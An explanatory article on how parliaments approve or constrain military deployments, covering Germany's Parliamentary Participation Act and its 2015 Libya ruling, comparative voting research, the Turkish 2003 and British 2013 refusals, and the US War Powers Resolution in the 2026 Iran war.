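Under the Act's emergency clause, the government may send soldiers before asking for approval if danger is imminent and the operation cannot wait. It must then request approval without delay, and the mission must end if the Bundestag refuses. The same applies to rescues in which a public debate would endanger the people awaiting help. In either case the government must inform the Bundestag in a suitable way before and during the operation.

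An evacuation in 2011 tested this clause. As Libya slid into civil war, the Bundeswehr flew 103 Germans out of Tripoli on 22 and 23 February without armed soldiers on board. The foreign and defence ministries then decided to evacuate the staff of German companies from Nafurah, a desert town near an oil field. The foreign minister telephoned the leaders of the parliamentary groups on the evening of 25 February. According to *Das Pegasusurteil* (2015), a paper by the German soldiers' association DBwV, two transport aircraft landed the next afternoon with 20 paratroopers and military police, who carried machine guns and rifles with telescopic sights. The aircraft took 132 people to Crete, 22 of them German, and nobody was hurt.

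The Greens demanded a vote after the fact. The foreign minister refused, first because the operation was humanitarian and later because he had not expected fighting. The Greens sued and lost, but the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 23 September 2015* went against the government on most of the principles. The judges found that flying armed soldiers into a civil war required parliamentary consent, and that neither a humanitarian purpose nor the small size of an operation removes this requirement. The government also cannot decide conclusively whether danger was imminent, because the court can review that question in full.

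The Greens lost because the operation was over. A vote under the emergency clause decides only whether a mission continues, and a refusal does not make the earlier days unlawful. The judges reasoned that parliament has nothing left to decide once the soldiers are home, and that the court decides whether the government acted lawfully. The government must still promptly inform the whole Bundestag, as a rule in writing, of its reasons and of how the operation went. Most legal scholars had thought that the Bundestag must take part even after an operation ends.

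That reasoning works well for an evacuation, which few members would have opposed. But it also applies to any other emergency operation that ends before the Bundestag can meet, including a raid or an air strike that lasts an hour. In these cases, the German government only has to notify the Bundestag, not get its prior consent. The remaining safeguard is a lawsuit over whether the emergency was real, and the Libyan case took more than four years to decide.

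### Speed and NATO's rapid forces

Much of the German debate has been about how the need for a parliamentary vote affects allies. NATO increasingly relies on units that several countries staff together, such as the crews of its AWACS surveillance aircraft, and on forces that must be ready to move within days, such as the Very High Readiness Joint Task Force it set up in 2014. If one member has to wait for a vote, the others may have to wait too, or fly without part of the crew. The Bundestag appointed the Rühe commission to work out how parliament could keep its rights as the alliance became more integrated.

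Experts and the government told the commission that allies doubted whether Germany would take part in joint operations. The doubts went back mainly to 2011, when Germany at first kept its crews off AWACS flights over Afghanistan and withdrew them from the aircraft during NATO's Libya campaign. In both cases the government, not parliament, had decided against taking part, and the Bundestag could not approve a deployment that the government had not requested.

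The commission also reported that the Bundestag had approved all 138 requests the government had made since the 1994 ruling. Of the 100 approved under the Act up to May 2015, 56 were decided within 16 days of the request and 92 within 30 days. For 21 requests, the whole debate took place within a single sitting week. The commission found that drafting a mandate inside the government often took longer than passing it.

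These totals mix new missions with renewals, which are not urgent. Four cases with known dates suggest that the Bundestag moves much faster when soldiers are waiting to deploy. The dates for the start of the mission against Islamic State come from a decision of the Federal Constitutional Court (2019).

| Mission | Cabinet decision or request | Bundestag vote | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Islamic State, new | 1 December 2015 | 4 December 2015 | 3 |
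| Aspides, new | 16 February 2024 | 23 February 2024 | 7 |
| Against Islamic State, renewal | 13 October 2016 | 10 November 2016 | 28 |
| IRINI, renewal | 8 October 2025 | 13 November 2025 | 36 |

Even three days could be too long for a force that has to move at once. The commission's answer was the emergency clause, which lets the government agree to an operation in NATO's council, send troops and seek approval afterwards. This solves the legal problem but does not quite settle the allies' worry, because a chancellor unsure of a majority may hesitate to send troops whom the Bundestag could recall a week later.

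The figures also leave out political delay before the government makes its request, because they count only the days from request to vote. In mid-June 2026 the government wanted the cabinet to adopt the Hormuz mandate within a week and the Bundestag to pass it quickly, according to ntv's *Kabinett soll Hormus-Einsatz schon kommende Woche beschließen* (2026). *Abgeordnete zögern mit Bundeswehr-Mandat in Straße von Hormus* (2026) describes how members of the governing coalition resisted a vote before the summer recess. By 22 June the government was playing down the prospect of such a vote, according to dpa-AFX's *Regierung dämpft Erwartung an Hormus-Mandat vor Sommerpause* (2026).

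The commission proposed modest changes. Soldiers in permanent NATO and EU headquarters would need no mandate unless they served in a conflict zone or directly operated weapons used there. The law would presume that certain training, observer, supply and medical missions involve no fighting. A bill along these lines would also have required the government to report to the Bundestag every year on the capabilities that allies share, and on what would happen to an operation if Germany stayed out. The report was meant to inform members of these dependencies before a crisis, while they still had time to object. In early 2017 the Christian Democrats halted the bill because they feared it would narrow the government's freedom instead of widening it.

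### When Germany or an ally comes under attack

The Act does not govern an attack on Germany itself, and German soldiers need not wait for a vote to defend German territory. Under Article 115a of the Basic Law, the Bundestag declares a state of defence by a two-thirds majority, with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states. If an attack has begun and parliament cannot act in time, the declaration counts as made from the moment the attack began.

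Defending an ally is different, because German soldiers would be fighting abroad. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government cited self-defence and alliance solidarity when it joined the American-led Operation Enduring Freedom, but it still needed the Bundestag's approval, and Gerhard Schröder tied that vote to a vote of confidence. German troops can be stationed in Lithuania without a mandate as long as the government has no concrete expectation that they will fight. If Russia attacked, they could be in combat before the Bundestag met, and the government would have to rely on the emergency clause, which the judges justified partly as protecting Germany's ability to defend itself and its allies.

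### Limits on how soldiers fight

Because a mandate must state the capabilities to be used, it can restrict the means as well as the mission. In December 2015, under a mandate for up to 1,200 soldiers, Germany joined the campaign against Islamic State with reconnaissance jets, a tanker aircraft and a frigate, but did not offer to bomb. The limit applied only to German weapons, so allied aircraft could still use German reconnaissance pictures to choose targets.

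The Aspides mandate restricted the use of force itself. It allowed German sailors to defend merchant ships in straits and international waters. A German frigate could shoot down a drone heading for a tanker, but the mandate gave it no authority to destroy the launch site in Yemen. American and British forces were attacking such sites at the time under their own orders. Allied commanders call national limits of this kind caveats and have to plan around them.

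A mandate seldom specifies operational details, which the Bundestag's research service regards as the government's sole responsibility. The Bundestag can therefore approve a mission that excludes strikes on land, but it does not choose which drone to shoot down. Buying armed drones is a separate decision that goes through the budget committee. A mandate could exclude autonomous weapons from a particular mission, as the Aspides mandate excluded attacks on launch sites, but the government would have to write that limit into its request because the Bundestag cannot add it.

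## How parliaments have voted and what the votes changed

German governments have never lost a vote on sending soldiers abroad, and governments elsewhere seldom lose one, so requiring parliament's agreement might change nothing. The voting record cannot rule this out, but there is other evidence from the few parliaments that have refused and from studies comparing what countries with strong and weak parliaments did in the same wars.

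### Who votes against missions

Wagner, Böller and colleagues, in *Voting on the Use of Armed Force*, counted about 250 votes since the end of the Cold War on government proposals to use military force. The votes took place in ten countries (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Slovakia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States). The collection grew to 514 votes in *Parliamentary Deployment Vote Database Version 2* (Ostermann, Böller and colleagues, 2019). *Introducing the Parliamentary Deployment Votes Database* (Ostermann and Wagner, 2024) describes a version with 1,022 votes in 21 countries between 1990 and 2019.

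Some parliaments vote far more often than others. By early 2017 the Bundestag had voted more than 140 times, largely because German mandates expire. The US Congress had authorized military interventions three times since the end of the Cold War, in 1991, 2001 and 2002. An average across all votes up to early 2017 would therefore mainly describe German missions, many of them routine renewals.

Governments nearly always win these votes, usually by wide margins. Wagner calls refusals "extremely rare" and names two, by the Turkish parliament in 2003 and the British House of Commons in 2013. In the Bundestag, an average of about 13 percent of votes went against a mission between 1990 and 2016, and no parliamentary term averaged more than 23 percent.

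To compare margins across countries, researchers borrowed an agreement index from studies of the European Parliament. If *m* is the share of members who chose the most popular of the three options (yes, no or abstain), the index is (3*m* − 1)/2. It equals 1 when everyone votes the same way and 0 when members divide equally among the three options. An even split between yes and no, with no abstentions, scores 0.25.

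In France, Germany, Spain and Britain between 1991 and 2016, the average index of agreement in votes on military missions ranged from 0.98 in Spain, during José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero's second government, to 0.46 in Britain after the 2015 election. The British figure rests on a single vote, which approved air strikes on Islamic State in Syria by 397 to 223. In every other parliamentary term, members agreed more about military missions than about other business. Under President François Hollande, the French index was 0.94 for missions and 0.54 for everything else. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because parliaments often pass uncontroversial laws without recording how each member voted.

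Opposition to military missions comes mainly from the left. Support is lowest among radical-left parties, higher among greens and social democrats, and highest among liberals, conservatives and Christian democrats. It falls again among radical-right parties. Ostermann and Wagner found this pattern in Western and Eastern Europe, East Asia and North America. One explanation is that parties that want a larger welfare state do not want the armed forces to compete for the money. Another is that the right tends to believe that strength deters enemies, while the left worries more that it frightens them into arming.

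In *The Democratic Politics of Military Interventions*, Wagner (2020) compared deployment votes with party manifestos, expert surveys and two centuries of votes in Congress. The book also examines what members of parliament said about Afghanistan and Islamic State in Britain, Canada and Germany. Parties on the right tended to cite national security, while parties on the left tended to warn that force would make the conflict worse.

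Parties vote against missions less often when they are in government, although their place on the left-right scale predicts their votes better. In the four European countries, opposition parties cast on average 42.8 percent of their votes against missions, compared with 2.4 percent for governing parties. The German Greens voted unanimously against deployments in the early 1990s. After they joined the government in 1998, their share of no votes fell to 4.7 percent and then to 1.2 percent. It rose again when they left office, but not to its old level.

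A vote against a mission can also be a vote against the government. In November 2001, Schröder tied the vote on sending troops to Afghanistan to a vote of confidence in his government, and the Christian Democrats voted against a mission they supported. The Bundestag approved the mission by 336 votes to 326. Only four Greens voted against, so the narrow margin is a poor measure of how many members opposed sending troops.

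### Turkey, 1 March 2003

The United States planned to invade Iraq from the north, through Turkey, as well as from Kuwait. In February 2003 Turkey's Grand National Assembly let American engineers upgrade Turkish bases and ports. The Turkish government then asked the assembly to admit up to 62,000 American troops, with 255 aircraft and 65 helicopters, for six months. The same motion would have authorized Turkish troops to enter northern Iraq. The United States offered about $6 billion in grants and much larger loans in return.

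The governing Justice and Development Party (AKP) held almost two thirds of the seats, so it could have passed the motion alone. But polls showed that about nine in ten Turks opposed the war, and the party's leaders, who favoured the motion, let members vote as they wished. After a closed debate, 264 members voted yes, 250 voted no and 19 abstained. The motion seemed to have passed until the opposition pointed out that the constitution required a majority of the members present. Abstaining members counted as present, so the motion needed 267 votes out of 533 members and failed by three.

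Ships carrying the equipment of the US Army's 4th Infantry Division waited off the Turkish coast for weeks, then sailed through the Suez Canal to Kuwait. The division entered Iraq in April, after the main battles of the invasion. Instead, the United States relied on paratroopers, special forces and Kurdish fighters in the north. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, later argued that a full northern front would have caught more of Saddam Hussein's forces and left a weaker insurgency. Nobody can test that claim, but it indicates how much the Pentagon thought it had lost.

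The refusal changed the invasion plan and kept Turkey out of the ground war, but it did not stop the invasion. The Assembly later approved other forms of cooperation with Washington. On 20 March, as the war began, it voted 332 to 202 to open Turkish airspace to American military aircraft. In October it agreed to send Turkish soldiers to help stabilize Iraq, but the government dropped the deployment after Iraqi leaders objected.

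### Britain, 29 August 2013

On 21 August 2013 a nerve agent attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. President Barack Obama had earlier warned the Syrian government against using chemical weapons, and his administration prepared air strikes. David Cameron, the British prime minister, wanted to take part and recalled the House of Commons from its summer break.

No law required Cameron to seek Parliament's approval. Strong (2014) traces the expectation of a vote to the debates on Iraq, Libya and Syria, beginning with Tony Blair's decision to ask for a vote on the Iraq war in 2003. In the interview *The War Powers Convention*, Strong says Blair wanted to reassure reluctant Labour MPs and win legitimacy for a war that lacked clear public support. Cameron gave MPs a veto partly to persuade them that he was not repeating Iraq.

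The government's motion condemned the use of chemical weapons, accepted that the response might require military action, and promised a second vote before British forces took part. It did not itself authorize an attack. Labour's alternative set more conditions but also left room for force. The Commons rejected Labour's version by 332 votes to 220 and then the government's by 285 to 272, with 30 Conservatives and several Liberal Democrats voting against their own government. Most members had supported one of two texts that allowed for military action, yet neither passed. This fits Strong's judgment that the vote "said more about party politicking than anything else".

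Cameron accepted the result at once, although it bound him only politically. Two days later Obama announced that he had decided to strike Syria but would first ask Congress to authorize it. He mentioned the British vote in his statement. On 4 September the Senate's foreign relations committee approved a resolution by 10 votes to 7, but opposition was growing in the House of Representatives. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and on 10 September Obama asked congressional leaders to postpone the vote, which Congress never held.

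It is hard to say how much of this followed from the British refusal. Obama had his own doubts about the strikes, and more than a hundred members of Congress had already asked for a vote. But losing his closest ally made it harder to act without a vote in Congress.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by June 2014 its roughly 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country. The agreement only partly disarmed Syria, since government forces used nerve agent again in 2017. Germany's Bundestag sent soldiers to support the operation to destroy the chemicals, and some members of the Left Party voted yes, the only time any of them had supported a military mission.

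### Requests that governments do not make

The two refusals help explain why a high approval rate does not prove that a parliament is a rubber stamp. If ministers request only what members will accept, as Wagner argues German ministers do, governments lose only when they misjudge their parliaments, as the Turkish and British governments did. A parliament with great influence may then refuse almost no requests.

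The totals miss cases like Obama's request. He wanted to use force, asked Congress for approval, saw that he might lose and accepted another solution. Because neither chamber voted, the episode does not count as a refusal.

This argument could also excuse any parliament that never votes no, since a loyal majority would produce the same voting record. But the two explanations imply different government behavior. If ministers adjust their plans to what parliament will accept, countries with strong parliaments should stay out of more unpopular wars or send troops under tighter limits. If the majority simply obeys the government, a legal veto should make little difference to which wars a country joins or how it limits its troops.

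### The invasion of Iraq

The Iraq war is an unusually good test of parliamentary vetoes, because voters across Europe opposed it. Dieterich, Hummel and Marschall (2008), in *Strengthening Parliamentary “War Powers” in Europe*, argue that a parliament can be expected to use its veto as an "emergency brake" only when the public strongly opposes a war. In a January 2003 Gallup poll of the 25 countries that were in the European Union or about to join it, at least 60 percent of respondents in every country, and often more than 80 percent, opposed taking part without a United Nations mandate. Differences in public opinion therefore cannot easily explain why some governments joined the war and others did not.

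In *»Kriegsspielverderber«?* (roughly, "spoilsports of war"), Dieterich, Hummel and Marschall graded each country's part in the invasion on a five-step scale. The table compares the grades of countries whose parliaments could veto a deployment beforehand or end it afterwards with those of countries whose parliaments could do neither.

| Part in the invasion | Parliament had a veto (17) | Parliament had no veto (8) |
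|---|---|---|
| Ground combat troops | None | Poland, United Kingdom |
| Air or naval forces | Denmark | None |
| Support troops in the region | Czech Republic, Lithuania | Spain |
| Only bases, transit or overflight | Estonia, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Netherlands, Slovakia, Slovenia | Belgium, Cyprus, France, Greece, Portugal |
| No part | Austria, Finland, Luxembourg, Malta, Sweden | None |

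Three of the 17 countries with a parliamentary veto sent forces, as did three of the eight without one. The odds of sending forces were therefore 2.8 times as high in countries without a veto (3 to 5, compared with 3 to 14). Using other cutoffs for a strong parliament or for taking part raised the ratio to between 3.5 and 5.3. On the full scales, the rank correlation between parliament's power and the country's involvement was −0.38, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one.

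These numbers only weakly support the idea of a parliamentary brake. If the six countries that sent forces had been picked at random, at least three would have come from the group of eight about 27 percent of the time. The full scale gives a firmer result, but four of the five countries that took no part, Austria, Finland, Malta and Sweden, were outside NATO and had traditions of neutrality or non-alignment. Dieterich and colleagues reply that NATO members also differed widely among themselves, but accept that 25 cases are too few to control for other causes.

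The table also cannot show whether parliament caused the restraint. Schröder opposed the war himself, so the Bundestag never had to stop him. France's parliament had no power to prevent the country from taking part, but France stayed out because its president opposed the invasion. The clearest case of a parliament overruling a government that wanted to help is Turkey, which is not in the sample.

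Some parliaments also had the power to block deployments and did not use it. The Danish parliament approved sending a submarine and a warship by 61 votes to 50, and Lithuania sent support troops although its parliament had one of the strongest vetoes. In a later version of the study, *Bringing democracy back in*, Dietrich, Hummel and Marschall (2015) again found that countries with strong parliaments were significantly less involved, but acknowledged that several puzzles remained.

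Tests on other wars have produced weaker results. Wagner studied five missions and between 25 and 35 countries. Mello (2019), in *National restrictions in multinational military operations*, describes the results as modest evidence that strong parliaments keep countries out of wars. Governments tend to join missions that allies treat as a test of solidarity, whatever the domestic rules. *Political Regimes and Institutional Design as Factors in War* (Lytvyn and Demchenko, 2026) examined 59 wars between 1919 and 2020 and found no significant difference between presidential and parliamentary systems in how likely they were to start a war. But this doesn't test the effect of requiring parliament's approval, since a parliamentary system may give its parliament no say over deployments.

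The fourth row of the table points to a gap in most consent rules, which gave parliaments a say over sending troops but not over letting the invading forces use bases, ports or airspace. Fourteen countries, including war critics such as Germany, France and Belgium, gave this kind of help. Dieterich and colleagues count them as staying out because they put none of their own soldiers at risk. Turkey's constitution required a vote on admitting foreign troops, which is why its parliament was able to refuse them.

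### Limits on the troops who go

Parliaments may have more influence on what soldiers do once they are abroad. According to Wagner, the political scientists Stephen Saideman and David Auerswald found that countries with powerful parliaments demand caveats, the national limits on what their forces may do, more often than other countries. The finding fits the idea that governments win support by making concessions, because ministers can offer caveats to members who would otherwise vote no.

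During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Germany and Norway both sent aircraft but did not allow them to carry out general bombing of ground targets. German Tornados carried missiles to suppress Serbian air defences, and Norway ruled out ground attacks for its F-16 fighters. Mello attributes such limits partly to legal constraints. Both governments wanted to support their allies, but the campaign had no UN authorization, and national law or custom restricted offensive operations. The limits let them take part while avoiding the operations that were hardest to justify at home.

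The most directly relevant comparison is *Peaceful legislatures?* (Coticchia and Moro, 2020), which examines German and Italian interventions from the end of the Cold War to the 2011 Libya campaign, using parliamentary debates, strategy documents, and interviews with soldiers, politicians and experts. The two publics had very similar attitudes to military action, so public opinion is unlikely to explain why their armies operated differently.

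Coticchia and Moro describe two ways parliament influences a government's military missions. The government has to spend time and effort bargaining for approval, and it is damaged politically when a public debate exposes a mission as dangerous or badly planned. Both effects were stronger in Germany than in Italy. In Afghanistan, the Italian government could change troop numbers and how its soldiers operated more freely than the German government could. Italian governments usually funded all their missions through a single decree, so a member who wanted to reject the Afghan deployment had to vote against the peacekeepers in Lebanon and Kosovo as well. The Bundestag voted on each mission separately.

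For much of the Afghan war, German mandates confined the troops largely to Kabul and the north, allowing only temporary help elsewhere, while the heaviest fighting was in the south and east. In March 2007, the Bundestag approved Tornado reconnaissance aircraft by 405 votes to 157. The mandate excluded close air support and described restrictions on passing the aircraft's findings to the separate American-led counter-terrorism operation. Mandates seldom include limits on what allies can do with information.

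Allied commanders had good reason to dislike caveats. Every restriction on one country's troops left more of the dangerous work to others, and commanders who needed reinforcements had to check which governments would let their troops come. Mello accepts that caveats make operations less effective but adds that some countries would not have sent any troops without them.

A caveat also restricts only the forces it names. The Bundestag had sent no bombers to Afghanistan, but on 4 September 2009 a German colonel near Kunduz ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. American jets dropped the bombs, killing about 100 people, many of them civilians, in one of the deadliest air strikes of the war.

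The evidence for parliamentary influence is therefore stronger on the conduct of missions than on the choice of wars, but it comes mainly from a few European countries. Caveats can also originate outside parliament. Germany had coalition governments throughout the Afghan war, and a coalition partner can demand limits in cabinet before members of parliament see the text. Germany's reluctance to use force after 1945 affected ministers as well as members. Researchers can seldom show who asked for a particular limit.

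### Sharing the blame for Afghanistan

A different criticism is that these votes shield governments from opposition. A party that has voted for a mission shares responsibility for it. If the mission goes badly, the party's leaders cannot easily attack the government without admitting their own mistake, and ministers can remind them how they voted. The large parties may then prefer not to discuss the war at all, leaving voters without an effective opposition on it.

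*The Unintended Consequences of Parliamentary War Powers*, by Mello and Philippe Lagassé, finds that votes on Afghanistan reduced political questioning of the mission in both Canada and Germany, although German governments need parliament's consent and Canadian governments do not. The paper concludes that voting undermined the purpose of parliamentary control, because it reduced scrutiny without making the mission more legitimate.

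In May 2006 Canada's Conservative government gave the House of Commons only a few hours to debate a two-year extension of the military mission in Afghanistan, which passed by 149 votes to 145. In March 2008 the Conservatives and the Liberals, the main opposition party, agreed on a further extension to 2011 and passed it by 198 votes to 77. That agreement left the two largest parties with little to argue about over the war in that autumn's election, even though Canadian soldiers were dying in Kandahar.

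In *Parliamentarizing war*, Lagassé and Massie (2023) examined 59 Canadian deployments between 1950 and 2019, of which governments put 15 to a vote, and tested four possible reasons for holding one. The best predictors of a vote were a Conservative government and a mission that involved combat or the risk of it. The wish to avoid blame had less influence, and whether the government lacked a majority made almost no difference.

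The Canadian Conservatives had long argued for stronger parliamentary checks, whereas in Europe the left usually demands them, so their reasons for holding a vote may have been sincere. This only partly answers the criticism, because a vote held on principle can silence the opposition just as well as one held to protect the government.

A parliament does not necessarily scrutinize a deployment more when it has no vote on it. In 2005 Canada's Liberal government decided to move troops to Kandahar, the most dangerous part of their war, without asking the House of Commons for approval, and the decision attracted little parliamentary debate. In Germany, regular renewal votes forced ministers to defend the Afghan mission repeatedly, and the Left Party voted against it each time. Those debates may have been short and predictable, but a government that needs no vote can avoid them.

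Supporters and critics also disagree about whether broad agreement is good in itself. Wagner regards it as a benefit because a mission with wide support can survive a change of government, so allies can rely on it. But broad agreement also makes a failing mission harder to stop. Which effect matters more depends on the war, and members have to vote before they know how it will go.

Parliaments can reduce the danger if, when they approve force, they also set up later checks that do not depend on the parties that voted yes. Canada's 2008 motion also provided for a special committee on the Afghan mission. In November 2009 a diplomat, Richard Colvin, told that committee that Canadian soldiers had handed prisoners to Afghan authorities who probably tortured them. The government refused to release uncensored documents, and in April 2010 the Speaker of the House ruled that members had a right to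 see them.

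## When governments act without consent

A consent rule matters most when a government wants to use force without a vote. The United States has a statute for that situation, and Britain has a custom. In 2026 President Trump fought a war with Iran that Congress never authorized, and the statute did not stop him. British ministers have ordered a series of short air strikes since 2018 and explained them to the House of Commons afterwards.

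### Sixty days, then thirty

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in November 1973 over Richard Nixon's veto, after years of war in Vietnam and a bombing campaign in Cambodia that Nixon had kept secret. It requires the president to consult Congress, whenever possible, before sending forces into hostilities, and to report in writing within 48 hours of sending them. A report of hostilities starts a 60-day clock, and by law the clock also starts if the president should have filed such a report but did not.

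By day 60 the president must stop using the forces unless Congress has declared war, authorized the operation, extended the period, or cannot meet because of an attack on the United States. The president can take up to 30 more days to withdraw the troops by certifying in writing that their safety requires it, but may not use that time to continue the campaign.

Under this scheme a war would end if Congress did nothing. Section 5(c) of the law also let Congress end a war sooner by ordering the troops out at any time through a concurrent resolution. Such a resolution needs only a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president for signature or veto.

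### What *Chadha* changed

Ten years later the Supreme Court undermined that faster exit in an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha*. Officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a foreign student, to stay in the country, and the House of Representatives had overturned their decision under a law that let either chamber do so. The justices held that Congress can change legal rights and duties only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. A concurrent resolution does not go to the president, so section 5(c) is usually considered unconstitutional, although no court has ruled on it, according to Anderson's *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (2026).

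In 1983 Congress created a fast track for joint resolutions, which, unlike concurrent resolutions, go to the president. It applies only in the Senate, where it stops a minority from blocking the vote by filibuster. In the House, the majority's leaders can still keep a joint resolution from reaching a vote. House members who oppose a war use concurrent resolutions instead, because the 1973 law lets them force a vote on those, even though the result probably isn't legally binding.

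After *Chadha*, opponents of a war need two thirds of each chamber to end it over a veto. With all 100 senators voting, 34 can block the override. During Trump's first term, Congress passed two resolutions to end military action, one in 2019 on Yemen and one in 2020 on Iran, but PolitiFact notes that neither had enough votes to override his veto. However, Anderson points out that the majority behind the Yemen resolution later put limits on some activities into the annual defence bills, and that Trump accepted them because he needed the rest of the legislation.

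### Why courts decline

*Chadha* left the 60-day limit intact, because it does not depend on any later resolution. But American courts have avoided enforcing it. In 1990, 54 members of Congress sued to stop George H. W. Bush from attacking Iraq without authorization. The judge rejected the argument that courts could not rule on the question, but found the case premature because a majority of Congress had not taken a position. In 1999, Bill Clinton kept bombing Serbia past day 60, after the House split 213 to 213 on authorizing the air campaign. Representative Tom Campbell and other members sued, and an appeals court held that they had no standing, since Congress had its own means of stopping the war.

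Courts have also treated some of these disputes as political questions that judges should not answer. Several courts have suggested they might step in at a "constitutional impasse", when Congress as an institution has formally opposed the president. Before June 2026, the two chambers had never both adopted a concurrent resolution to end a war, so no judge had faced an impasse in that form.

### Authorizations without an end date

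Presidents have had less need to defy the 60-day limit when they could rely on an old authorization. In September 2001 Congress authorized force against those who had carried out the attacks of 11 September and those who had harboured them. Successive presidents extended this authorization to "associated forces" of al-Qaeda. In 2014 Barack Obama applied it to Islamic State, a group that had broken with al-Qaeda and was fighting its Syrian branch. Government lawyers also cited the 2002 authorization for war against Saddam Hussein's Iraq when Trump ordered the killing of Qasem Soleimani, an Iranian general, in Baghdad in 2020.

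Congress repealed the 1991 and 2002 Iraq authorizations in the annual defence law that Trump signed in December 2025. The 2001 authorization is still in force. The repeal had little effect on Trump's later action against Iran, because he relied on powers that the Constitution gives the president directly, not on an old authorization.

### Iran: the first sixty days

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Trump notified Congress on 2 March, so the 60 days that the War Powers Resolution allows for military action without congressional approval ended on 1 May, according to CBS News.

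According to Anderson, the executive branch generally holds that a president may use force without Congress if it serves important national interests and if the operation's nature, scope and duration fall short of a "war" in the constitutional sense. The executive bases this on history, arguing that presidents have often used force and Congress has seldom objected. A campaign that hit 13,000 targets in 38 days is hard to describe as short of war in that sense. But the executive has sometimes suggested that the limits may not apply when a president acts in self-defence. Representative Brian Mast, who led the opposition to withdrawal in the House, defended the war by citing decades of Iranian attacks, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026).

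Democrats forced repeated votes in both chambers. The table gives the main ones from April on, with votes for withdrawal first.

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | House | 213–214 | Rejected a withdrawal resolution |
| 30 April | Senate | 47–50 | Rejected a withdrawal resolution |
| 14 May | House | 212–212 | Resolution failed on the tie |
| 19 May | Senate | 50–47 | Released a joint resolution from committee |
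| 3 June | House | 215–208 | Adopted a first concurrent resolution |
| 16 June | Senate | 47–48 | Declined to release another resolution from committee |
| 23 June | Senate | 50–48 | Adopted the House's first resolution |
| 15 September | House | 220–204 | Adopted a third concurrent resolution |
| 24 September | Senate | 49–50 | Rejected the House's second resolution, from July |
| 19 November | Senate | 48–51 | Rejected the House's third resolution |

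In the first Senate vote in early March, Rand Paul of Kentucky was the only Republican in favour (Michigan Public, 2026). By mid-April, in the second week of a ceasefire, the House was one vote short of a tie (Associated Press, 2026). Mast guessed that the count would be different after 60 days (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### Day 60 and after

On 1 May Trump wrote to Congress that the deadline did not apply because hostilities had "terminated", although he made clear that the war might be far from over (PBS News, *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply*, 2026). The navy kept enforcing a blockade of Iranian ports, which international law treats as a use of force. The War Powers Resolution does not define hostilities and has no rule on whether a ceasefire stops or resets the clock. The Reagan administration used a similar gap in 1987 and 1988, when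 it reported its clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf as separate incidents.

The deadline changed some votes. Susan Collins of Maine, who had said that Congress should have to authorize any war longer than 60 days, broke with her party on 30 April. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska did the same on 13 May. The next day two House Republicans, Tom Barrett and Brian Fitzpatrick, voted against their party's position on the war for the first time, according to The Washington Times (2026), which dates the change to the missed deadline. Others let the deadline pass. PBS News reported that Josh Hawley of Missouri had told reporters Congress would need to vote on an authorization at the end of 60 days, but he was not among the Republicans who backed the withdrawal resolutions of June, September or November. Murkowski drafted an authorization, but the Senate's Republican leader would not commit to a vote on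 it.

The House adopted its first concurrent resolution on 3 June, after Republican leaders postponed a vote they seemed likely to lose. The resolution directed the president to remove American forces from hostilities with Iran, except those needed to defend the United States or its partners from imminent attack. The House had passed resolutions of this kind on Somalia in 1993, Iraq in 2014 and Iran in 2020, but all three stalled in a Senate committee.

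Absences helped Senate Democrats pass an Iran war powers resolution. On 16 June they had fallen one vote short, with Paul, Collins, Murkowski and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana on their side, according to DeCamp's *Senate Fails To Advance Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026). A week later two Republicans, Mitch McConnell and Dave McCormick, were away. Jewish Insider's *Senate approves House-passed Iran war powers resolution in largely symbolic move* (2026) explains that Democrats could go straight to final passage because a concurrent resolution did not need the usual preliminary votes. If both absentees had voted no, the Senate would have tied at 50 and the resolution would have failed.

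This was the first time both chambers had used section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution to tell a president to end a war. According to Al-Monitor (2026), a White House official said the vote had no legal force, and the White House maintained that the law was unconstitutional. Representative Gregory Meeks, who sponsored the measure, insisted that it was binding. ABC News' *Senate again fails to adopt Iran War Powers Resolution despite growing criticism* (2026) reported that the administration did not change its strategy and called the effort "poorly timed and meaningless".

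The majority lasted one day. On 24 June Trump berated Republican senators at a closed lunch, and that night the Senate rejected a similar measure (CBS News, *Senate rejects measure to restrict Trump's Iran war powers*). Cassidy had changed his vote after a briefing by officials. On 23 July the House adopted a second resolution, and within hours the Senate blocked a separate one (Zengerle, 2026, *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers*).

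ABC7 Los Angeles' *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026) reported that by September seven House Republicans were voting to end the war, up from four in the earlier votes. In the Senate, Thom Tillis of North Carolina also voted to end it, complaining that the administration had not told senators enough about its aims. This was the Senate's 14th vote on an Iran war powers resolution, and the chamber had adopted only one. Even the strongest House vote, 220 to 204, was 63 votes short of the two thirds needed to override a veto.

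The midterm elections on 3 November went badly for Republicans, partly because of the war, but the Senate rejected the House's third resolution on 19 November. Collins, Murkowski and Paul were the only Republicans to vote for it, and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania was the only Democrat to vote against it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*. By late September the war had killed 18 American service members and wounded more than 800, and 50,000 were still deployed in the region. The war was still unresolved in early December, and the new Congress meets in January 2027.

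### The lawsuits

On 24 September NIAC Action, an Iranian American advocacy group, asked a federal court in Washington to rule the Iran war unconstitutional because Congress had not declared it (Hurowitz, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump’s Iran War*, 2026). On 4 December Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault* (2026) reported that eight Iranians who had lost relatives in the war were also asking a court for such a ruling. Bereaved families can point to a more concrete injury than members of Congress who lost a vote.

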